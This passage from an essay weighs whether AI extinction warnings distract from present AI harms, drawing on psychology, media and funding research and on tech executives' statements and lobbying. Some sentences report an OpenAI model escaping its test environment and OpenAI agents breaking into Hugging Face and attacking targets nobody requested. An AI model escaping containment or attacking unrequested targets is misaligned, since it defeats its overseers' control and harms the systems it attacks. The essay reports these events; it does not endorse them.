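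Extinction is more uncertain still, and critics sometimes treat that uncertainty as enough reason to dismiss the risk. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) calls extinction risk an "ideological distraction" because nobody had observed the things it depends on, such as AI that keeps improving itself or acts strategically on its own. He lists misallocated resources, regulatory capture and public paralysis among the consequences but doesn't measure any of them. His argument relied on the record up to November 2025, and arguments of that kind go out of date quickly. Within a year, the OpenAI model had left its test environment. OpenAI's poor security made the escape possible, but the model still had to look for a way out.

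A company can be suspected of deceiving the public about a danger even when the danger is unsettled. On secondhand smoke, the appeal judges cared about what the tobacco companies themselves knew. An AI company would be open to the same accusation if its researchers privately accepted a serious risk of extinction while it told legislators there was none. Coxon's account of what AI researchers believe would be evidence of the private belief, but there is no matching public denial from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives say much the same thing in public.

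None of these writers has internal documents like those used against the cigarette makers in court. The closest evidence in the Grey Hoodie Project is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" about its technology. These would support a charge of manufactured doubt, since they show a company softening research on its own products. They are weak support for the distraction charge, because an executive trying to frighten the public about extinction would be unlikely to want a positive tone. The case against Meta and YouTube could force the release of internal documents like the cigarette makers', but it concerns addictive design, so those documents are unlikely to show why anyone signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.

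## What the distraction claim predicts and how it can be tested

People who call extinction warnings a distraction mean different things by it. Aidan Gomez worried about the public's "mind space", Joy Buolamwini about money and legislators' attention, and Emily Bender about the companies' motives. Any of these complaints could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. The table splits the charge into five claims.

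| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People worry less about present harms | People who have read extinction warnings rate present harms as less serious than people who haven't | Their concern stays level or rises, in a study large enough to detect a modest fall |
| News and public attention to present harms falls | After a burst of extinction news, outlets run fewer stories on present harms than they otherwise would have | They run as many as expected, or more |
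| Laws and enforcement weaken | Bills stall or regulators drop cases because officials have turned to extinction | Officials pursue present harms as before, or deal with both in one law |
| Money and researchers leave | Funders cut grants for work on present harms to pay for extinction research, and researchers switch fields | New donors and newcomers account for the growth of extinction research |
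| Companies intend this | A plan, payment or instruction to use extinction warnings against laws on present harms | Private papers in which executives express the same fear they express in public |

A newspaper might drop a story on hiring software to run an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, while its readers remain just as worried about hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, also distinguishes effects on individuals from effects on institutions. The review accepts that an experiment in which extinction stories left concern about current harms intact is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

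A critic also has to say how large the effect must be to matter. If extinction talk displaced one in every hundred parliamentary hearings on present harms, that would hardly be a reason for scientists to keep quiet.

### The charge as a formal argument

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the critics' complaints as an argument with two premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

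- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public discussions of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. Together, the two premises imply that the talk does distract, so a defender of the warnings has to reject at least one of them.

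Swoboda and colleagues reject most of both. Executives dominated policy discussions in other industries long before anyone warned about extinction from AI. As for framing, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so the company was worried about a present harm. On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also deny that attention and resources given to one problem must always be taken from another.

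Their verdict of "largely unsupported" is fair for the case critics had made by then. But the reconstruction is easier to refute than the charge. As written, its second premise applies only if all four effects occur, though any one of them would support the charge. A critic who conceded the points about investment and executives could still complain that politicians had turned to future systems. None of the four effects concerns what ordinary people worry about, or whether researchers and funding move away from the study of present harms.

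Some of the examples also prove less than they seem to. Newsom's veto shows that a bill about catastrophic risk can fail, but the legislature had already spent time passing it. Swoboda and colleagues excuse the UK AI Safety Summit's emphasis on existential risk by arguing that international meetings deal with global issues, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and not on habitat loss. But governments hold climate summits to discuss the climate, whereas the hosts of an AI summit had to choose which AI risks to discuss, and the critics object to that choice.

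Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be "some" distraction if companies talk only about abstract future systems and openly play down current harms. They also describe a real trade-off, in which someone worried about bias may want to clean up the data that AI models learn from, while someone worried about extinction may think this ineffective.

Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Readers can check the paper's examples because they are public, but a critic might have picked different ones.

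Swoboda and colleagues conclude that attention to immediate harms has not decreased and in some cases has grown, relying partly on a 2023 analysis of search trends and funding by Grunewald. This comparison over time is the weakest step in their argument, because attention can grow and still be lower than it would have been without the extinction warnings.

### Rising numbers and falling shares

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of newspapers published these stories about AI in two successive years.

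| | Extinction stories | Present-harm stories | Present harms as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 500 | 91% |
| Second year | 300 | 600 | 67% |

The share of stories about present harms fell by 24 percentage points, although newspapers ran 100 more of those stories than before. Critics of the warnings can cite the first figure and defenders the second, but neither shows whether extinction stories displaced other coverage.

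To test whether extinction warnings displace coverage of present harms, a researcher has to estimate how many present-harm stories newspapers would have run if extinction had stayed out of the news. Suppose they ran 600, along with 250 additional stories about extinction. If they would otherwise have run 700 present-harm stories, extinction coverage displaced 100, or 0.4 for each additional extinction story. If they would have run 550, extinction coverage brought in 50 more, perhaps because editors who had run a piece on extinction wanted one on bias to go with it.

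Nobody can observe the 700 or the 550, but a second group of newspapers that ignored the extinction debate could provide an estimate. If their coverage of present harms rose by 40 per cent, that would suggest the first group had been on course for 700 stories, and a rise of 10 per cent would suggest 550. The estimate depends on how well the two groups match. Papers that ignore extinction may take little interest in AI generally, in which case their coverage would have grown slowly anyway and the estimate would be too low. A researcher could reduce this problem by choosing papers whose AI coverage had grown at the same rate as the first group's before the warnings began.

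The same difficulty arises with real data. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), counted British tweets containing the word "climate". These made up 0.145 per cent of the tweets they collected in the year before March 2020 and 0.064 per cent in the first months of the pandemic. The number of climate tweets probably fell too, because the total number of tweets would have had to more than double to keep it the same. But the earlier period included the youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, so some of the decline might have happened without Covid.

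### Whether worries compete

The best-known psychological explanation for distraction is the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that people can worry only so much, so a new worry displaces an old one. Weber (2006) warned that frightening people about global warming might make them care less about other dangers. Her main evidence was an experiment in which farmers in Argentina rated their worry about politics, climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10 while making planting decisions. After seeing a forecast of bad weather, they made the same decisions again and worried more about the climate and less about politics, though nothing political had changed. In both rounds, the farmers who worried most about politics tended to worry least about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

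Ekinci and Van Lange (2023) report in *Lost in between crises* that only 14 farmers took part. With so few people, a correlation as strong as −0.50 would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the two worries were unrelated. Weber's other example was that Americans seemed less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such changes are hard to interpret. Ekinci and Van Lange cite a poll in which the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47 per cent in 2006 to 35 per cent in 2009. The financial crisis may have used up people's worry, or politicians may have changed what they told their supporters about the climate.

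Covid allowed a much larger test. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber, followed attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that their views on the seriousness of climate change had hardly changed. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites a finding that worry about the climate decreases during armed conflicts.

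Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent part of people's pool of worry. If so, the Covid studies may understate the risk that extinction warnings distract from present AI harms, because fewer people have spent decades worrying about biased software.

The rival hypothesis is affect generalisation, the idea that being frightened of one thing makes people more anxious about others. Ekinci and Van Lange trace it to a 1983 study by Johnson and Tversky. In economists' terms, worries are substitutes under the finite-pool hypothesis, like tea and coffee, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. Under affect generalisation they are complements, like tea and milk, so more of one tends to mean more of the other. Worries about extinction and biased software ought to be stronger candidates for complements than worries about Covid and climate change, because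 the first two concern systems made by the same companies.

### Limited space on the agenda

Attention in news and politics is more firmly limited than worry is. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for. Each arena, such as the press or a parliament, has a limited "carrying capacity", and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. This favours extinction over, say, an error in a benefits system. Drama matters a great deal in disaster reporting. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), estimated that a drought has to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of appearing on American television news as a volcanic eruption that kills one.

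Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, put rough figures on the limits. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of The New York Times usually carried seven or eight. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average was no more than four or five. Zhu then modelled how two issues compete for public concern. With a single rival, the equation is

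ΔP = b × M × Q − c × N × P

Here P is the share of people who name an issue as the country's most important problem, and ΔP is the change in that share from one week to the next. M is the previous week's coverage of the issue, Q is the share of people who name the rival issue, and N is the rival's coverage. The constants b and c measure how readily coverage wins people over. The first term is the share of people who switch to the issue from its rival, and the second is the share who switch away from it. When P is small, N × P is small too, so if hardly anyone calls biased software the country's most important problem, extinction stories can't draw many people away from it.

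Zhu tested the idea on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. Concern about either the deficit or the war reduced concern about the other. But stories about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. If reporters treat biased software as an early sign of a wider loss of control, extinction stories could likewise increase concern about present harms. The data were limited because Zhu had only 16 polls for the 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them.

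The pattern does hold over a longer period. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and described relations between issues as "essentially competitive". Issues tied to materialist values, usually meaning economic and physical security, tended to compete, while those tied to less material concerns tended to support each other. By that reasoning, extinction should compete more with fraud and job loss than with privacy or fairness, which a study of AI news could check. However, respondents were asked about the most important problem, so someone who moves extinction to the top of her list has to move something else down, even if it worries her as much as before.

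The similarity between extinction risk and present harms may therefore affect the public and institutions in opposite ways. It makes it easier for people's worry about one to spread to the other. But it also means that the same technology reporters, parliamentary committees and sometimes civil servants deal with both, so the two issues compete for their time. Extinction warnings could distract committees from present harms even if they don't distract the public.

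### Experiments with a forced choice

Worry is the easiest of the five to test, because researchers can randomly assign what people read. Ekinci and Van Lange gave some of their 402 British participants a text about Covid and the others a history of doors. They published their plan in advance so that they couldn't look for a convenient result afterwards. The Covid text made people more anxious but didn't change their willingness to act on climate change. The researchers had calculated that they needed 395 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so a study of 50 people that found no distraction would be very weak evidence that there was none.

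People rating their worries can give everything ten out of ten, so they don't have to choose between topics, as legislators and editors must. An experiment could instead ask parliamentary aides to fill ten hearing slots from a long list of topics that included AI extinction, several present harms of AI, and unrelated subjects such as farm subsidies. Half the aides would first read a briefing on extinction.

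Suppose the aides who had not read it gave three of the ten hearing slots to present harms and none to extinction, while those who had read it gave extinction one. If that slot came equally from all the others, present harms would lose 0.3 of a hearing on average. A larger loss would mean that AI topics compete with each other in particular, and a smaller loss, or a gain, would mean that interest in extinction also raises interest in present harms. The list has to include unrelated subjects, because if it contained only AI topics, any gain for extinction would have to come from another AI topic, and the experiment would find displacement whatever the aides thought.

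A similar experiment could ask editors to lay out a front page, and researchers might be able to go further with real newspapers. *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) mentions a field experiment in which American local papers ran stories on selected topics on randomly chosen days, which increased public discussion of those topics by more than 60 per cent. If newspapers agreed to do the same with stories about AI extinction risk, researchers could also count the stories they ran on present harms that week.

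### Events, placebos and crowded news

Without an experiment, researchers can use an event study, which compares coverage before and after an event with a known date. News archives are large enough for this method, which Fetzer and Garg (2025) applied to natural disasters using 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. The timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on the news, but people choose when to issue extinction warnings and may do so when AI is already in the news. Jacob Coxon's resignation is probably a better event to study than a planned statement, since an employee's decision to leave is less likely to depend on that week's news about biased software. One event is never enough, though, because something else may have happened the same week.

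To test whether extinction warnings specifically reduce coverage of AI's present harms, a researcher can repeat the analysis on a placebo topic, one the warnings shouldn't affect, such as water pollution. If stories about water pollution fall as much as stories about AI fraud, the warnings have no special effect on coverage of present AI harms. Either they crowd out all other news or the week was unusually busy.

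Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether Donald Trump tweeted about other things when the news was bad for him during his first two years as president, and whether this reduced the unfavourable coverage. On days when The New York Times and ABC News reported more on Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, Trump tweeted more about China, jobs and immigration. The next day, coverage of the investigation fell. Each additional mention of those topics was associated with about 0.4 fewer mentions of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the Times. That estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the result for the Times and ABC combined passed it. As a placebo test, they replaced the investigation with Brexit and other subjects that posed no threat to Trump, and the pattern disappeared. They accept that their data can't prove that the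 tweets caused the fall in coverage.

Even if extinction stories displace coverage of present harms, this matters much less if regulators ignore the news. Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether officials respond to the news by studying about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The US government was less likely to send relief if a disaster happened during the Olympics. Because the Olympics have nothing to do with how badly people need help, Eisensee and Strömberg concluded that coverage of the Games had pushed disasters off the news and that officials respond to the news. However, officials might also have been watching the Olympics themselves. Researchers could test in the same way whether regulators open fewer investigations into AI systems when reports of harm come out during a week crowded with other news.

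### Budgets, grants and company files

Zhu thought budgets were the best measure of what governments care about, because money spent on one thing isn't available for another. A researcher could compare what a government spends on enforcing discrimination and fraud law against AI companies with what it spends on testing for extreme risks, before and after it took up extinction. Hearing hours and the number of enforcement cases would also help. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) divides the debate into people who fear extinction, critics who stress present harms, and "accelerationists" who think regulation threatens innovation. The comparison has to account for this third group, because accelerationists may be the reason a law on biased software fails, and they would oppose a law on extinction too. Evidence of displacement would therefore have to show officials moving time or money from one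 risk to the other, since a general retreat from regulation would be weak evidence.

Weber describes another habit that might affect legislation, the single action bias. People who take one step against a danger often feel they have dealt with it and take no more. Radiologists often stop searching an X-ray after they find one lesion. A parliament that had passed a law on the most powerful AI systems might likewise treat AI as dealt with. The evidence is about individuals, though, and parliaments have opposition parties that can point out what a law omits.

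Research on charitable giving provides the best model for testing whether extinction warnings divert money from present harms. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) found that big fundraising appeals increased donations to the charity running them, with no later fall. Other charities also received more at first but less later, because donors had merely given sooner than they otherwise would have. Data from only the first few weeks would have made it look as if appeals increased donations to every charity. Grants for AI research often run for years, so a study of them would need to cover a longer period.

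Causes sometimes compete for donations. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2020), in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, combined records from the American Red Cross and the US election regulator and found that natural disasters abroad reduced Americans' political donations. But extinction research may compete with causes other than AI's present harms, since donors influenced by effective altruism might otherwise have funded work on malaria or pandemics. Grant records can show whether a foundation cut one programme when it started another, and publication records can show whether individual researchers moved between fields.

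Testing whether companies intend to distract requires a different kind of evidence. Kayser-Bril thinks the AI industry "floods the zone" with future risks, and if this is a response to bad publicity, Lewandowsky and colleagues' method could detect it. Executives would talk more about extinction after a scandal over one of their products, or when a bill on present harms moves forward, but not after events that don't threaten them. The companies with the most to lose from laws on present harms would also give the most warnings. Even a clear pattern would leave some doubt about intent, because journalists may ask executives about every kind of risk after a scandal.

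Company files could remove that doubt. The equivalent of the American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan would be an AI company's strategy paper that recommended talking about extinction to delay a particular law. Messages in which executives told each other they were frightened would count against the claim, at least for that company. Failing to find an incriminating memo would be weaker evidence against it, because courts normally make a company hand over only the files relevant to the case.

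## Evidence of motive in statements, lobbying and paid campaigns

Nobody has published an AI company's plan to use extinction warnings against a law, so the evidence about motive comes mostly from executives' statements and their companies' lobbying and paid campaigns. If the distraction charge is right, companies should warn of extinction most when laws on present harms threaten them. If the counter-charge is right, they should play the danger down, especially when a law to reduce it looks likely to pass.

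### What executives said up to 2024

Garrison Lovely's December 2024 article noted the warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and also reviewed what the leaders of the biggest technology companies had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Elon Musk was the only one of their current heads to have said outright that AI could be an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had called the idea of a murderous AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and that it was no different from how a microwave works.

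The chief executives of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft generally did not warn of extinction, which counts against the distraction charge. Their companies had a great deal to lose from laws on privacy, hiring software or addictive design, so they had reason to give such warnings if doing so offered protection from those laws. However, Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, and Sundar Pichai of Google named losing control of the technology as its downside.

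Lovely also retold a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and asked him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. This is closer to a stated purpose than any evidence offered for the distraction charge, and it supports the counter-charge. But Zuckerberg may have thought Musk's warnings were wrong and could lead to bad laws. In 2016 he told an interviewer that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid.

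Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his public position the most. In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI was founded, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. That November he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and in September 2024 he published a hopeful essay in which the only drawback of AI he named was disruption to jobs.

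Lovely blamed pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. A harsher reading is that Altman emphasized the danger while doing so attracted money and staff, then stopped when it began to lead to laws. He might also have changed his mind as chatbots turned out to mostly follow instructions. None of these explanations fits the distraction charge well. OpenAI faced more complaints about present harms in 2024 than in 2022, including a copyright suit from The New York Times, so if it had been using extinction warnings to deflect such complaints, it had reason to continue.

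### The warnings of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That catastrophe would be well short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing afterward.

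In his essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz found Musk's support surprising because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

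Zuckerberg did not join the calls for a coordinated approach. He wrote that every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months without first demanding that others do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) put him closer to Huang, who had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

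Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told CBS there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, and that since the warnings made no sense to him, the people giving them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) also reports that Huang considered concern about AI safety legitimate and wanted companies to put more engineering effort into safety. A few days later, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations, Huang called fears of an existential threat a "distraction", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026).

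Huang, the head of the world's most valuable company, now makes a distraction charge too. Like Sacks, and unlike Emily Bender, he wants lawmakers to hold off on new rules for AI. He also has an obvious interest, because a slowdown would probably reduce chip sales. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, treated the CBS interview as a hardening of his position since August, when he said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks can be reconciled, though, because Huang doesn't believe companies that say their products can't be controlled. He told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that if companies insist on this, "we have to shut the labs down".

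| Executive | Before 2023 | 2023 and 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Signs the extinction statement, then plays the danger down | Agrees that the industry must slow down |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Discusses the risk from superintelligence, first in 2013 | Signs the statement, then writes at length about AI's benefits | Calls for a slowdown |
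| Elon Musk, now SpaceX | Warns repeatedly of existential risk | Signs the letter asking for a pause | "Dario is right" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of a takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Nothing being built in the next year poses such a risk | Each company should see to its own safety |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | | Has never worried about it | "0% chance" of the end of the world by 2030 |

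### The sales pitch

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings advertise the product. He thinks the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end the species. He accepts that the risks may be real, but says the warnings help sell the technology whether or not anybody intends them to. He also notes that the 2023 letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

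But as Swoboda and colleagues argued, ChatGPT could have set off both the letter and the money. Serazio's own research on advertising also weighs against his conclusion. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other advertisements promote AI for organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If the fear of extinction sold AI to the public, companies would presumably use it in their commercials.

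Investors might be more easily impressed by danger than families are. But Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting to investors of a possible market worth $30 trillion, an ordinary boast for a company. Companies can also promote AI's power without warning of its danger. At a White House meeting in late September, Huang pressed Amodei over his warnings and led a push to rename AI "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026) in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*. People like Nick Bostrom have long used "superintelligence" to name the thing they fear.

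### The bid for capture

The other cynical reading is regulatory capture, in which a company warns of danger to get rules that suit it. On the night of Amodei's essay, David Sacks, who had by then left the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Berkowitz suggested a similar motive, that the companies might avoid harsher limits by volunteering for some. Congress was seven weeks from an election, some legislators were begging to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal.

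Anthropic has only partly met Sacks's challenge. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this and other voluntary measures as first steps. But inspection does not itself slow development, and embedding evaluators costs a company much less than delaying a model. Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable. In September he had promised that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", an odd promise if the warnings are meant to prove that he puts prudence above profit.

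Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes the most careful version of the capture argument because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he says, though he doesn't extend this to Altman or Musk. But he says that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. The government would make every company adopt the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also says that Amodei would revise the proposals if they got in the company's way.

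Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Entry-level staff at Anthropic earn around $400,000, and he thinks an outsider doing similar work in the same office for a fifth of that would soon apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron until Enron collapsed in fraud.

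This is a good objection to evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, but a weaker account of what Amodei wants. The September essay already asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment. In November he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. An executive who wanted only self-regulation would be unlikely to ask for a statutory speed limit. Karpf could reply that a speed limit benefits the leading company. But Altman and Musk, who were behind by his account, also endorsed the slowdown, and a critic could just as easily say that they wanted time to catch up. Self-interest explains very little if critics can attribute it to companies whether they are ahead or behind.

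Huang has a different theory of capture. He told CBS that the people giving the warnings were not really asking for more laws and wanted to "be relieved of the laws we do have". He didn't name the laws, but his claim has some support. Amodei conceded that some kinds of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support, probably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. The cigarette makers' campaign also began with an agreement between rivals. But even if Huang is right, relief from competition law would do little to help companies escape responsibility for most present harms, because the laws on fraud and discrimination would still apply.

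### The case for sincerity

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks all of these stories are plainly false. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

For the first, he relies on a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over our future. About 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

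Those figures make it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear. They don't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because they don't compare outsiders with people inside the companies. Researchers who worry about extinction may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. Academics who don't work for a company may still have company grants, as Abdalla and Abdalla found for more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace. But it's hard to see why a grant from Google would make a professor say that AI might kill everyone.

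The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. This report and the survey can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A researcher can put the chance of eventual extinction at 10 per cent and still think that people who expect it by 2030 are exaggerating.

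Alexander also points to people who gave up money to warn about AI. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit and later estimated about a 50% chance of doom once AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became campaigners, while Yann LeCun runs an AI company valued at $3 billion and isn't worried. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned.

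The evidence about Amodei is stronger. Alexander found a 62-page transcript from October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, in which he discusses strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worried about superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried that companies racing to build advanced AI would neglect safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate, which is roughly what he proposed nine years later. Because he didn't found his company until 2021, he can't have made up the fear in 2013 to protect it.

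The same argument works less well for Altman. He published his blog post only months before OpenAI was founded, and by that summer he was helping to start the company and joking that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Consistency over time also counts in favour of people who dismiss the warnings. Huang said in 2023 roughly what he says now, and Zuckerberg has been dismissive since at least 2016, so they are probably sincere too. But both men already ran large technology companies when they first said these things, so nobody can check what they thought before they had a commercial interest.

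Evidence that executives are sincere rebuts the claim that they made the danger up. It doesn't rebut Karpf, who accepts that they are sincere, or Serazio, who thinks the warnings work as marketing either way. A better reply to Serazio is that warnings could lead to a ban, which Sanders was proposing in September 2026.

### What the companies lobbied for

A company's lobbying is better evidence of motive than its speeches, because a change in the law has real consequences for it. The best example for the distraction charge is a paper OpenAI sent European officials in 2022, in which it argued that GPT-3, the model it was then selling, was not in itself a high-risk system and should not be treated as one under the AI Act. Time reported this in June 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just signed an extinction warning and was touring the world's capitals calling for AI to be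 regulated. His company had privately worked to lighten the rules on systems people were already using. However, the argument Time reported was only about classification, and OpenAI did not ask the officials to worry about extinction instead.

Musk's company xAI came closer to doing what the charge predicts. In July 2025 the EU invited AI companies to sign a voluntary code on complying with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most extreme risks, and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. A company that accepted rules on future risks to avoid rules on present harms would do the same. But Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, and dislike of copyright rules is common in the industry.

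The American record fits the counter-charge better. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman had signed the *Statement on AI Risk* fifteen months earlier, argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

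The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter successor, and Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat companies that already followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. It might reasonably have wanted to avoid three sets of paperwork, or it might have been trying to avoid the strictest set. Anthropic's support is easier to reconcile with its warnings, although Karpf would point out that SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic was already doing.

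Most of the big companies fought SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. If the distraction charge were right, they would welcome such bills, because a legislature busy with catastrophe has less time for biased software. They may have disliked laws on both catastrophic risks and present harms, in which case they were not keen for extinction warnings to succeed.

### Leading the Future

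Leading the Future, a super PAC, runs the most expensive campaign against AI laws. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future spends against politicians who have tried to regulate AI. When Alex Bores ran for Congress, it targeted him. He is the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a state law on the most powerful AI models.

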